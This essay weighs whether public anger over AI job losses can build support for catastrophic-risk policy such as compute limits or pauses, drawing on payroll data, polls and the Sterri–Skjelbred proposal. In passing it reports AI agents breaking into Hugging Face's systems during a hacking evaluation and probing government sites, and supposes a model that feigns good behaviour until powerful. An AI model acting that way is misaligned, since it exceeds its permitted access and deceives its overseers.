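# Can a Backlash Against AI Job Losses Build Support for Policies on Catastrophic AI Risk?

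## What the two agendas want, and what is known about AI and jobs

Job-loss backlash is political anger at artificial intelligence (AI) over jobs that people have lost to it or expect to lose. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, or that humans permanently lose control of their future, because somebody misuses an AI system or because the system acts against human intent. Many people fear for their jobs, and far fewer act politically on a fear of catastrophe, so people who want laws against catastrophic risk might gain votes, money and allies from the anger over jobs. That depends a good deal on whether the two groups want the same laws. Most of the evidence is American.

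### What each side asks for

Safety advocates, meaning people and groups whose main aim is to reduce catastrophic risk, want rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their mildest demand is that someone other than the developer test each new model before release, for example to see whether it could help a beginner engineer a virus, and that models that fail stay off the market. Support for such testing extends well beyond safety groups. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire, a China and technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations who wants the United States to keep its lead in AI, would let the government test models before deployment, as it does drugs. He also calls a "draconian pause" in development politically unsustainable, and many safety advocates disagree with him on this.

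Some advocates of policies on catastrophic AI risk want a compute limit, which caps the computing power that developers may use to train models or install in data centers. They favor it because the strongest models need huge numbers of specialized chips, which inspectors can count. Others want a pause, during which nobody trains a more capable model. They usually want a treaty too, because a pause in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue.

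People who worry about jobs want a longer and less settled list of policies, including job guarantees, income for people who lose their jobs, and a share of AI companies' profits for everyone else. Unions also tend to want employers to have to bargain with staff before automating their tasks. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) adds royalties for people whose writing and pictures were used to train the models. McGuire proposes retraining programs, income support and taxes on the productivity gains. People who favor such help disagree about its form. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that a subsidy for hiring junior workers was tentatively the "least bad" fix he could think of, and he worried that job guarantees would lock in the structure the economy had when the law passed.

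### Rules on building models and rules on using them

Nearly everything on the safety list is a development-side measure: a rule on building or training AI models. A cap on the computing power that goes into a training run is one example. Job guarantees and bargaining rights are deployment-side measures, which govern the use of models that already exist, and the bluntest example would be a law that forbids insurers to replace their clerks with AI. (Taxes and income payments sit a little apart, since they mostly change who bears the cost of automation.)

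A cap on the computing power of new training runs would not stop companies from replacing workers with models that already exist. Suppose a developer sells an insurance company a model that can do most of a claims clerk's work. If the legislature then imposed a cap, the developer would have to shelve its next model, but the insurer could still legally let the clerk go, because running the existing model involves no new training.

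The same legislature could instead ban insurers from replacing clerks with AI. Even if every insurer complied, a developer could still train a model that can find and exploit flaws in power station software, and keep it for its own research instead of selling it. If the developer lost control of the model or a thief copied it, the ban would not protect the power stations.

Problems like this, with models still in internal testing, are a large part of why catastrophic risk became a mainstream topic in 2026. In July, during an evaluation of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, put the number of agents that joined the attack at about 700 in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).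 By late September OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

Real policies are less clear-cut than the examples of the clerk and the laboratory. A compute limit comes too late to protect the clerk, but it may well protect an accountant whose job only the next model could do. A ban on replacing workers shrinks the market for AI, which could leave developers with less money for training. Whether a test before release serves both agendas depends on what it measures. A model that is useless to a bioterrorist would pass a test for catastrophic risk, even if it processes claims perfectly and could take the clerk's job.

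Hazra and colleagues argue that AI safety cannot leave out the labor market, because replacing human labor could weaken both the direct control people have over society as voters and consumers and the indirect influence they have because institutions need their participation. If that is right, mass job loss is itself a way for humans to lose control of their future, and the two agendas share a goal. The argument is theoretical, though, and concerns the replacement of human work across a whole society. It gives safety advocates a reason to care about labor in general, but much less reason to fight for particular workers' jobs, which is what most labor politics is about.

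### What the job data show

The main evidence that AI has taken jobs comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for US employers, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in total. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a language model could do, and measures how employment in each group has changed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

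Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement across workers of all ages. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there are now 89, and there would be 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the rest. That shortfall, 21 out of 110, is the paper's headline figure of 19%. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in the data for July 2025.

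Jobs fell by 11%, and growth in other jobs accounts for the rest of the 19% gap, so the 19% is not the share of jobs lost. The fall came mainly from firms hiring fewer beginners, rather than firing people. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, and the gap is wider in the ADP sample, which leans toward large firms, than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revision, adds that correcting the data left the raw pattern largely unchanged but made the estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring more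 sensitive to modeling choices. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains after controlling for remote work. The pattern that seems hardest to explain without AI is that the declines cluster in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it as an aid.

A Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, finds a similar pattern in government records. In the fifth of industry-state combinations most exposed to AI, employment among workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT came out, again mostly because hiring dropped. The paper describes the drop in hiring as immediate, which slightly weakens the case that AI caused it, since hardly any firms could have reorganized their work around a chatbot within a few months.

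The best evidence against a large effect uses unemployment instead of payrolls. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who have a bachelor's degree and have left education. They focused on June, July and August 2026 because new graduates look for work then, and because they think 2026 may be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. Unemployment among young graduates runs nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 only with earlier summers. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. Including graduates who want a job but are not searching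 raised the rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

This is probably consistent with the payroll data, because a graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop lowers the count of young programmers but never appears among the unemployed. The payroll study does show young workers' employment rising in less exposed jobs. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) also reproduces Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures showing that 42% of recent US graduates were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026, meaning they worked in jobs that do not usually require a degree. The household survey could also miss a modest rise in graduate unemployment, since few of the roughly 60,000 households it reaches contain a recent graduate. Fairlie and Wu have good evidence against a collapse in graduate employment, but a gradual decline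 in the better entry-level jobs would be much harder to detect in their data.

Other economists blame remote work. Researchers at the New York Fed attribute 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic to it, according to The Daily Upside, on the theory that managers find it hard to train beginners from a distance. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between graduate unemployment in 2026 and occupations that people can do from home. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen for young workers without degrees, who are much less likely to hold jobs exposed to AI. A study of more than 21,000 US companies by the firms Ramp and Revelio Labs, which the economist Anders Humlum cited in NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), found that the number of entry-level staff grew by 12% in the two years after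 adoption at the companies that invested most in AI. That is weaker evidence than it may seem, because companies that are growing anyway have more money for AI subscriptions and more reason to hire.

The evidence from outside the United States is thinner but looks similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research, cites a Danish study that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment, and a British study that found that firms highly exposed to AI had slowed hiring, especially for junior posts. Youth unemployment in the euro area was 15.1% in early 2026, 0.6 percentage points above its 2023 average. The European Central Bank, quoted in *The Capability Transfer*, says there is not yet enough evidence to attribute the pattern to generative AI or to remote work.

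### Anger ahead of the losses

National unemployment shows no sign of an AI shock. The US rate stayed between 4.1% and 4.3% from March to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and it dipped to 4.0% in November. It had been 4.5% a year earlier, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). The economy was somewhat weaker than the November rate suggests, because people who stop looking for work aren't counted as unemployed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and the labor force shrank by 178,000 people, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). AI is also creating some jobs. Construction firms cut 4,000 jobs in 2025 but had added 95,000 in 2026 by the November report, partly because of the data center boom, according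 to the Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November as unemployment rate falls* (2026).

People believe the situation is considerably worse than these figures suggest. In a ZipRecruiter survey cited by NPR, 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field. Some of them may be right, given the payroll data, and a national average is little comfort to someone who has applied for 500 jobs. AI industry leaders have also added to the fear. Fairlie and Wu mention that Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI has since said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred. The three economists NPR interviewed disagree about what is happening now, but all of them believe a major shift in employment is under way. People are reacting to more job loss than has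 been measured, but that doesn't make the backlash unreasonable.

It may not take much to enlarge the backlash. Leicht thinks unemployment could realistically rise by one percentage point, or about 1.7 million Americans, even on the way to a richer economy, and that voters would not tolerate this patiently. He suspects that a much smaller event could trigger a political reaction, such as a company going under, blaming AI, and laying off 20,000 people in front of the cameras. Firms already blame AI for layoffs that have little to do with it, because it makes a convenient story. Young graduates are the workers likely to be hurt, and their parents, who vote, may react too.

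Much of the anger is about job losses that haven't happened yet, and this matters for safety advocates. A student who fears what the models of 2028 will do to her profession has a selfish reason to support a compute limit or a pause, since either would delay those models. An insurance clerk who has already lost her job to AI has no such reason, because the model that replaced her is already on sale. If losses do arrive on a large scale, many more people will be angry, but more of them will be in the clerk's position, and they may care more about income and job guarantees than about how AI labs develop new models.

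## The proposal to turn anger over job losses into support for a ban

*Automation and its Discontents* (Sterri and Skjelbred, 2025), a paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, makes the most direct case for using the backlash. Sterri and Skjelbred want a long-lasting international ban on research into more capable AI because they think humanity may not survive without one. They count a temporary moratorium as a ban if it gives researchers time to make advanced AI safe. They think workers are the people most likely to win a ban, but their plan depends on job losses being large and fast.

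### Accidents as warnings

The proposal began as a response to "accident leveraging", a plan that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne recommend in *AI Survival Stories*. When an AI accident or near miss happens, they think safety advocates should put their effort into using it to win a worldwide ban on research that makes AI more capable. Such a ban is one of the ways they list that humanity might survive AI, but they doubt that people would agree to it without a scare. To show the problem, they imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody dies, nobody demands a ban, and the best chance of preventing a later disaster is lost. Developers carry on, and in 2040 a stronger system gets around the same technology and destroys humanity.

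Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if an AI system clearly caused it, and if developers could not have avoided it with a small change to the system. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and Three Mile Island made nuclear reactors much harder to build. But air pollution kills roughly 7 million people a year, and governments have not systematically banned the machines that produce it.

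Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that the plan is ethical, since it seems to leave people exposed to accidents for the sake of a ban that may never come. They also doubt that it would work. A company can call a small accident a glitch and promise to fix it, and after a very large one it may be too late to act. There may also be no accident to use, because a dangerous model could behave well until it is powerful enough to stop pretending.

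In a published response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that they never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in the sense that matters morally, and that they only want advocates to be ready for them. This correction is fair, but it doesn't fully resolve the worry. In their original paper, they also suggest that people who take the plan seriously may have reason to favor making companies pay damages after an accident over requiring a license before release, and they concede that damages are less likely to prevent accidents.

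The events of 2026 are some evidence against the fear that no warning will come. The July break-in at Hugging Face was a fairly clear near miss. But OpenAI's later pause in training fell far short of an international ban, and a break-in during a test is the kind of failure that a company can promise to fix.

### Why job losses, and why fast ones

Sterri and Skjelbred expect the public to find mass job losses harder to explain away than an accident, because the losses don't look like a fault that can be repaired. If an insurer replaces its clerks with a model, the model is doing what the developer sold it to do.

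They are probably right about this, but job losses do badly on another condition for a ban, which is that AI must clearly be the cause. Remote work is a rival explanation, so it is very hard to show that AI kept any particular graduate out of a job. A company under pressure could plausibly blame something else for the losses and would not need to call them a glitch.

Sterri and Skjelbred want the job losses to come quickly. A sudden shock would make the cause more obvious, but they have other reasons. If automation comes slowly, new kinds of work have time to appear, and governments can calm people with small concessions. Workers who lose their jobs one at a time may blame themselves for not keeping up their skills. If many people lose their jobs at once, they are more likely to see themselves as victims of the same crisis, even across borders. A fast shock also causes more unemployment,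 because finding work and retraining take time, and some people won't retrain if they expect AI to take the next job too.

The drop in hiring in the American payroll data looks more like the slow version, and graduates who never get an interview have no laid-off colleagues to protest with. But Sterri and Skjelbred also say that "rational expectations" of widespread automation could mobilize people before it happens. This makes the plan more plausible, since Americans were already angry in 2026, when unemployment was not far above 4%. It also weakens the plan's most controversial assumption, that workers have to suffer first.

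### From anger to a ban

Once enough workers are angry, Sterri and Skjelbred expect unions and economic justice groups to take up the cause. Employers' organizations and small businesses might join them if rapid automation threatened to ruin them too. Labor movements would then press governments everywhere to sign and enforce a ban (though unions may not coordinate across borders well enough to do this). They think many people would by then agree that the safest course is to freeze AI at a level where it cannot threaten more jobs. The freeze would "incidentally" protect humanity from extremely powerful AI.

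This seems to be the weakest step, because workers who have already lost their jobs have little reason to prefer a freeze on new models to income or job guarantees. In April 2026, leaders of many of the biggest US unions appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders to attack "AI oligarchs". Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports that they called for an equitable rollout that gives workers control, which would still allow AI to be deployed.

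The best reply Sterri and Skjelbred could make is that people with jobs would outnumber the unemployed even in a very bad shock. At 10% unemployment, nine workers in ten still have a job they might lose to the next model. So a freeze could have many supporters if those workers care more about the next model than about what their employer does with the current one, though Sterri and Skjelbred don't really argue that they would.

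History is not encouraging either. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of a permanent ban on automation that came from labor unrest. The Luddites, who fought textile machinery in 19th-century England, lost. New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own gasoline, under a law that grew out of worries about automation, but this is a small exception to two centuries of mechanization. Labor unrest has usually won delays. A delay might be enough for people who want time for safety research, but it would be much less useful to anyone who thinks the ban has to last for centuries.

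Cappelen and colleagues add that fast automation could make a ban harder, because AI becomes harder to give up as the economy depends on it more. They are unsure whether this outweighs the extra public anger. This dependence matters less for a freeze than for a rollback, since a hospital or bank could keep using the models it already had.

### Leaving workers without help

If a slow transition weakens the movement, help for workers presumably does too, and Sterri and Skjelbred accept this. In the short run, they write, their argument might mean supporting policies that speed up automation and opposing policies that soften its effects, such as labor protections, taxes on AI deployment, and income transfers like a universal basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. They think accelerating automation may be the right strategy for a considerable time,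 because businesses have adopted AI slowly.

Socialists have long argued over a similar dilemma, whether to support reforms that improve workers' lives but might also make them content with capitalism. People who want to abolish animal farming have the same argument about welfare rules for farms. Whether relief dampens anger over AI is an empirical question, but even if it does, opposing relief would harm people on purpose, and Sterri and Skjelbred grant that their strategy is "ethically dubious".

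Their defense is that automation is normally an acceptable way to harm people. On a standard view in business ethics, a firm may replace workers with machines if doing so is profitable and the workers get proper notice, largely because automation makes almost everyone better off in the long run. This defense doesn't work for people who want a ban, because they would let automation harm workers and then stop the technology before it delivered most of the benefits that make the harm acceptable. Even if a firm may automate a job, that doesn't give others the right to oppose income support for the worker who loses it.

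Safety advocates could drop this part of the plan and keep much of the rest. The distinction between using an accident and causing one applies equally to layoffs. A safety group isn't exploiting angry workers in any objectionable sense if it campaigns with them for a compute limit, tells them openly that it mainly fears a catastrophe, and supports their claim to income if they lose their jobs. Similarly, a church doesn't exploit a shopworkers' union when both oppose Sunday trading. The safety group would be exploiting the workers if it hid its aims, or if it wanted their situation to get worse so that they would be more useful to it.

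Mass unemployment could also make a catastrophe more likely. Sterri and Skjelbred worry that it would increase the number of skilled people angry enough to use AI for an atrocity. It could bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make an international agreement harder to reach. It could also make countries less stable, raising the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

They answer that trying to prevent the shock would be infeasible, and dangerous if it succeeded. They think it would be infeasible because it is hard to build a coalition against AI before workers face a clear threat. The April 2026 meeting of union leaders is some evidence against this, since job data at the time showed no widespread displacement. The danger they see is that if governments banned the deployment of AI, investors could keep funding research while lobbying against the ban, and the models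 in laboratories would keep getting stronger. When the ban ended, society would face untested, highly capable models and sudden unemployment at the same time.

That is a serious argument against a deployment ban. But it is not a reason for advocates to oppose relief, because income support does not keep any model off the market. With income support, automation would continue at roughly the same speed, and fewer people would be desperate.

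Sterri and Skjelbred also say that there needs to be enough automation to alarm workers, but not so much that society "plunges into chaos or authoritarian rule". The rapid shock that is best for solidarity is also the kind most likely to end in chaos. It's unclear who would keep automation within these limits, since thousands of employers decide how quickly to automate and safety advocates have little influence over most of them.

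They hardly respond to the problem of credibility. They point out that a movement that has done nothing to prevent automation would struggle to lead workers against it. The plan would therefore need some safety advocates to speed up automation and trigger the backlash while others befriend the unions. They leave open whether anyone could coordinate this without the public finding out, and discovery would defeat the plan. But they have described it in an academic journal, and a union official who has read it could reasonably ask any safety group which of the two roles it is playing.

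Opponents of AI regulation already make a similar accusation. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar, claimed that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces much of the money behind groups that want strict AI rules to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The accusation doesn't convincingly explain why millions of people dislike AI, but it would be more convincing if safety advocates had deliberately made job losses worse.

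### Would mass unemployment come first?

The plan also fails if a catastrophically dangerous model arrives before the layoffs do. Employers face many barriers to automating jobs, while a laboratory faces fewer to building a model that could threaten humanity. Sterri and Skjelbred raise this objection and reply that frontier models need enormous investments, which will stop unless investors expect a profit. So companies probably have to launch one product after another to show that a profit is coming. If development works this way, rapid automation should come before models that threaten human survival through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

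Companies need money, but they can earn a lot of it without causing mass unemployment, for example by selling AI that helps their customers' employees do their work. Investors also provide money based on the profits they expect later. They might fund several more rounds of training after seeing one impressive product, even while most offices work much as before.

Elsewhere in the paper, Sterri and Skjelbred assume that investors are patient in this way. They argue against a deployment ban by saying that investors "biding their time" would fund research into models that nobody is allowed to use. But in answering the timing objection, they say that the money "will dry up" unless investors can expect a profit, and that companies need product launches to convince them. The two claims could be consistent if investors would wait out a ban they expected to end, but those investors should also be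 willing to wait out several years of slow adoption, in which case the dangerous model could still come first.

Sterri and Skjelbred also don't discuss how developers use models before selling them. A developer can use a new model for its own research for months, or indefinitely. This can be very valuable even if it brings in no revenue, because the model can help build its successor. Workers elsewhere wouldn't notice, and the developer could lose control of the model before it had caused any job losses.

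Mass layoffs may still come first. The Hugging Face break-in was very far from a threat to human survival, and models that do threaten it could be many years away, which would leave plenty of time for automation. But serious safety incidents occurred in 2026 while US unemployment was still low, which is at least weak evidence against the theory that mass job losses come first. The argument about investors also covers only misalignment, not misuse. If a model can help a beginner engineer a virus, people could misuse it as soon as its developer releases it, perhaps years before employers work out how to replace workers with it.

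### Leicht's three options

For the sake of argument, Sterri and Skjelbred treat the AI safety community as nearly a single agent that follows the plan perfectly. In practice, safety groups disagree about whether to get involved in labor politics at all. Leicht's early 2025 essay *AI Policy & Labor Politics* describes three things they might do once jobs become a central issue, and he thinks each would have drawbacks for them.

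AI safety advocates could ally with workers whose jobs are at risk, since both groups might support slowing AI development. Safety advocates have already sought support from a union, SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors, for SB 1047, a California AI bill. But if they joined a campaign against automation, officials who want faster technological progress, such as Sacks, would be much less willing to listen to them.

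Safety advocates could ally with AI enthusiasts. Many safety advocates believe that advanced AI could make the world far better if it goes well, so they have more in common with the enthusiasts than with people who want the technology to go away. In 2025 the enthusiasts also had influence in the White House. But if voters turned against AI and voted out the politicians who supported it, the next government might drop the safety agenda too.

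Safety groups could also stay out of the backlash and offer technical policies to anyone who will listen. This approach has had some success in Britain. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded over a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. Leicht thinks it is a poor way to win politically difficult policies, such as a slowdown or a large international body, because politicians are unlikely to take these on when none of their supporters are asking for them. Staying out is also hard to keep up, because a single safety group that takes sides can make all the others look partisan.

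Leicht worries more that job politics will crowd out everything else. People notice when they or their friends lose a job, they vote on it, and every major party is practiced at promising to protect jobs. Politicians could respond to the first big headline about AI layoffs by reviving policies drafted years ago. Leicht saw an early sign of this at the press conference for Stargate, a $500 billion data center project. The executives made dramatic predictions about what AI would do for science and productivity, but reporters kept asking about employment. He advised people working on any aspect of AI policy to prepare an answer to "but what does that mean in terms of jobs?"

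This has not fully happened. Catastrophic risk got a lot of attention in 2026, mostly because of what the models did, and Leicht himself told ChinaTalk that summer that parts of the US government were beginning to recognize what AI meant for cybersecurity, but that politicians in both parties did not yet know what to ask for. He expected them to wait for the midterm elections, see how much voters had cared about AI, and enter 2027 convinced that they had to do something. Crowding out would matter most then. Worrying about jobs may not stop voters from worrying about catastrophe, but Congress has time for only a few big AI bills. If the first is a subsidy for hiring graduates, many members may feel that they have dealt with AI.

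### The case for a broad coalition

Some organizers think safety advocates have little choice but to join the wider backlash. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the race to build stronger AI drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that safety arguments alone will never outweigh the industry's money and influence, and that Congress will write its AI laws with whichever organized groups turn up. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, says that extinction is his main concern and that advocates have to take "side roads" to reach it, through people's worries about their children or a data center near the local school. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) and other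 works on wording such appeals also advise against opening with extinction.

Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a movement of this kind would soon stop being about safety. Useful safety policies change as the technology changes, but changing a movement's demands is painful. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, would now be demanding something unworkable. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and use the count to decide when to switch from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling. So the movement would probably drift toward whatever its members cared about most. Leicht also thinks that public support for AI rules is valuable because it is obviously genuine, and that paying to organize it would make it easier to dismiss.

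McCoy calls this sort of view "anti-politics", and he has a point, since the politics of job losses will go ahead whether or not safety advocates take part. But Leicht is right that a popular movement is hard to control. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to run its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the language. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted in the online forum of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development and condemned the attack. Transformer argues that organized politics gives angry people something better to do. That seems likely, but it won't stop opponents from blaming the organizers.

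Leicht would prefer several narrow groups that each speak for a real constituency, such as artists or workers, and cooperate with safety advocates where their interests overlap. This would limit the damage from any one group's mistakes. The arrangement could easily go wrong if safety donors funded the groups quietly and a journalist found out.

To achieve much in Washington, a broad coalition also needs to include the right. A reader of Transformer pointed out that a purely left-wing movement will not persuade a right-wing administration, and that the populist right has its own reasons to hate permanent dependence on government payments.

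### One cause, or one enemy?

McCoy offers a more basic reason for the two groups to work together. He describes job losses and surveillance as "symptoms" of a problem, which is that a small set of investors and executives answer to nobody. Without asking workers or anyone else, these people could automate millions of jobs and build a model they cannot control. *AI populism's warning shots* describes a similar attitude among AI populists, who see AI as something that out-of-touch billionaires push on an unwilling public and don't much care whether it is useful.

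Much of this is true. Measures that make AI companies more answerable to outsiders, such as independent inspections or protection for whistleblowers, could serve both causes. But people who blame the same companies may want different remedies. Someone who mainly objects to concentrated wealth might want to break up the largest companies, tax them or make them share their profits. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests that construction unions could use the opposition to data centers to make demands about safety, job protection and the distribution of profits. Unions might win a share of the profits without making the models any less capable. Breaking up a large laboratory could increase the danger if five companies then raced to build what one had been building. A publicly owned laboratory could also lose control of a model.

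### Why unions might not trust safety advocates

Unions also have reasons to be wary of safety advocates, whatever the policy. The AI safety movement and the AI industry developed together. Fear of dangerous AI was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI, and effective altruism supplied money and staff for much early safety research. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared this to people deeply worried about climate change having founded the three biggest oil companies, and said you might think something was going wrong. A warning that AI could soon be powerful enough to end the world may sound a lot like the industry's advertising to someone whose job is at risk.

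The evidence for this distrust is mostly second-hand. Transformer quotes a former Biden official who told Politico that in Washington "on the left they think EAs are the devil", referring to effective altruists. The official was describing the political left in general, not unions in particular. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, thinks that most people outside Washington and Silicon Valley have no idea who safety advocates are.

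There is also some evidence that labor groups will side with an AI company on a particular issue when they agree with it. When the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two safety restrictions on its model Claude, labor groups representing more than 700,000 workers at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI urged those companies to refuse similar demands, Futurism reported. But these were technology workers objecting to military uses of AI, so the episode is weak evidence of how a union of clerks or truck drivers would see a campaign for a compute limit.

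Unions also have ties to AI companies. In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced a training center for teachers in New York with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*. It would be odd for a union that takes this money to reject a safety group just because some of its donors made their fortunes in technology. The group's response when workers lose their jobs should matter more. Supporting those workers' claim to income would be an easy way to earn some trust, but Sterri and Skjelbred argue against doing so.

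## What surveys and experiments show about job fears and support for AI limits

Even if unions came to trust safety advocates, a coalition would still need support from voters. Fear that AI will destroy jobs is widespread, but safety advocates would benefit only if it made people want limits on how companies develop AI, and if people cared enough about those limits to vote or campaign for them. There is much less evidence on these two points than on the fear itself, and several of the studies that campaigners cite measure something slightly different.

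### Fear for jobs, mostly other people's

In June 2026, 71% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier, according to TechSpot (2026). The share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life had risen from 37% in 2021 to 52%.

Europeans also worry about AI taking jobs. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The foundation is a nonprofit that wants the public to take up AI as a cause. The survey found that 57% were concerned about AI causing mass unemployment and 60% about it replacing human relationships. Futurion's *Under ytan* ("Under the Surface"), a similar Swedish survey from March 2026 with 2,013 respondents, also found that 57% were worried about mass unemployment, but 72% were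 worried about scam bots and 69% about automated decisions in war. So job loss is a common fear, but not the top one when people choose from a long list. Outside Europe and North America, people are often more positive about AI. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that majorities in most countries still think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, with Southeast Asians the most optimistic.

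Most people don't expect to lose their own job. In Sweden, only 29% of workers thought AI would automate their role to a large or very large extent, and nearly half expected little or no effect. *What's scaring people about AI?* (Travis M.) reports a similar pattern for AI risks in general. In that study, 55% of participants were highly concerned about the effects on society, and only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society.

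This complicates the argument about the insurance clerk and the student, which assumed that people choose policies to protect their own income. A retired teacher who worries about her grandchildren's prospects has no job to protect, but could easily support both income for the clerk and a limit on new models. People like her widen the coalition's pool of possible supporters. But people usually fight harder to keep their own jobs than to protect the wider economy.

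### Do people who fear for jobs want limits on development?

The most useful figures come from Futurion, which let Swedes pick any number of measures they wanted the state to adopt. The list included both rules on developing AI and help for workers, so support for the two can be compared directly.

| Measure | All ages | 18–24 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI companies liable for harm their models cause | 50% | 47% | 68% |
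| Require a "kill switch" for emergencies | 47% | 43% | 61% |
| Strengthen workers' rights | 37% | 36% | 42% |
| Independent evaluation of large models before release | 37% | 28% | 50% |
| State license to train models above a certain size | 37% | 37% | 45% |
| Support to help people stay in work | 34% | 31% | 36% |
| Extra unemployment pay for people laid off because of AI | 32% | 34% | 28% |
| Higher taxes on top-earning AI companies to fund support | 32% | 29% | 36% |
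| Rules on selling advanced AI chips | 25% | 20% | 35% |

Futurion concludes that Swedes would rather prevent harm than compensate for it. Testing and licensing had at least as much support as any form of help for workers, which is encouraging for safety advocates. But the gap is only a few points, and stronger workers' rights tied with both. Regulating chip sales, which would do the most to help inspectors enforce a compute limit, had the least support.

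The age pattern, however, suggests that fear for jobs may not be driving support for development-side measures. Six in ten Swedish students said the future of working life scared them, yet only 28% of people aged 18 to 24 wanted independent evaluation before release, compared with 50% of those over 65, most of whom no longer have a job to lose. Older people chose more measures overall, about four each compared with three for the youngest group. The only measure they chose less often than the youngest group was extra unemployment pay.

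Age is a rough proxy for fear about jobs, though, and old and young Swedes differ in many other ways. The youngest group also favored training licenses slightly more than extra unemployment pay. A comparison between people who fear for jobs and people who don't would settle the matter, but Futurion broke down its policy results only by age.

Seismic's five-country data contain a similar hint. The foundation sorted respondents into 20 groups by their attitudes and looked for the ones most likely to take action on AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes two of them. The "World Guardians" tend to be affluent and fairly old, and they don't think their own jobs are especially vulnerable. Yet they are the group most likely to say there is not enough regulation of AI (60%). The "Tech-Positive Urbanites" are twice as likely as the average respondent to believe AI could soon do almost everything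 in their job. They seem promising recruits for the coalition because they protest much more than average, but they also use AI avidly and could easily want both protection at work and better models.

Most Americans support limits on AI development when pollsters ask directly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, found that 64% of American adults want developers to hold off on superhuman AI until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, or never to build it. For "expert-level" AI, the figure was 57%. If people were thinking mainly about jobs, one might expect at least as much opposition to expert-level AI, since it could already replace human experts. The slightly higher figure for superhuman AI suggests that many people have other reasons for wanting limits, though a seven-point gap between two abstract questions is weak evidence.

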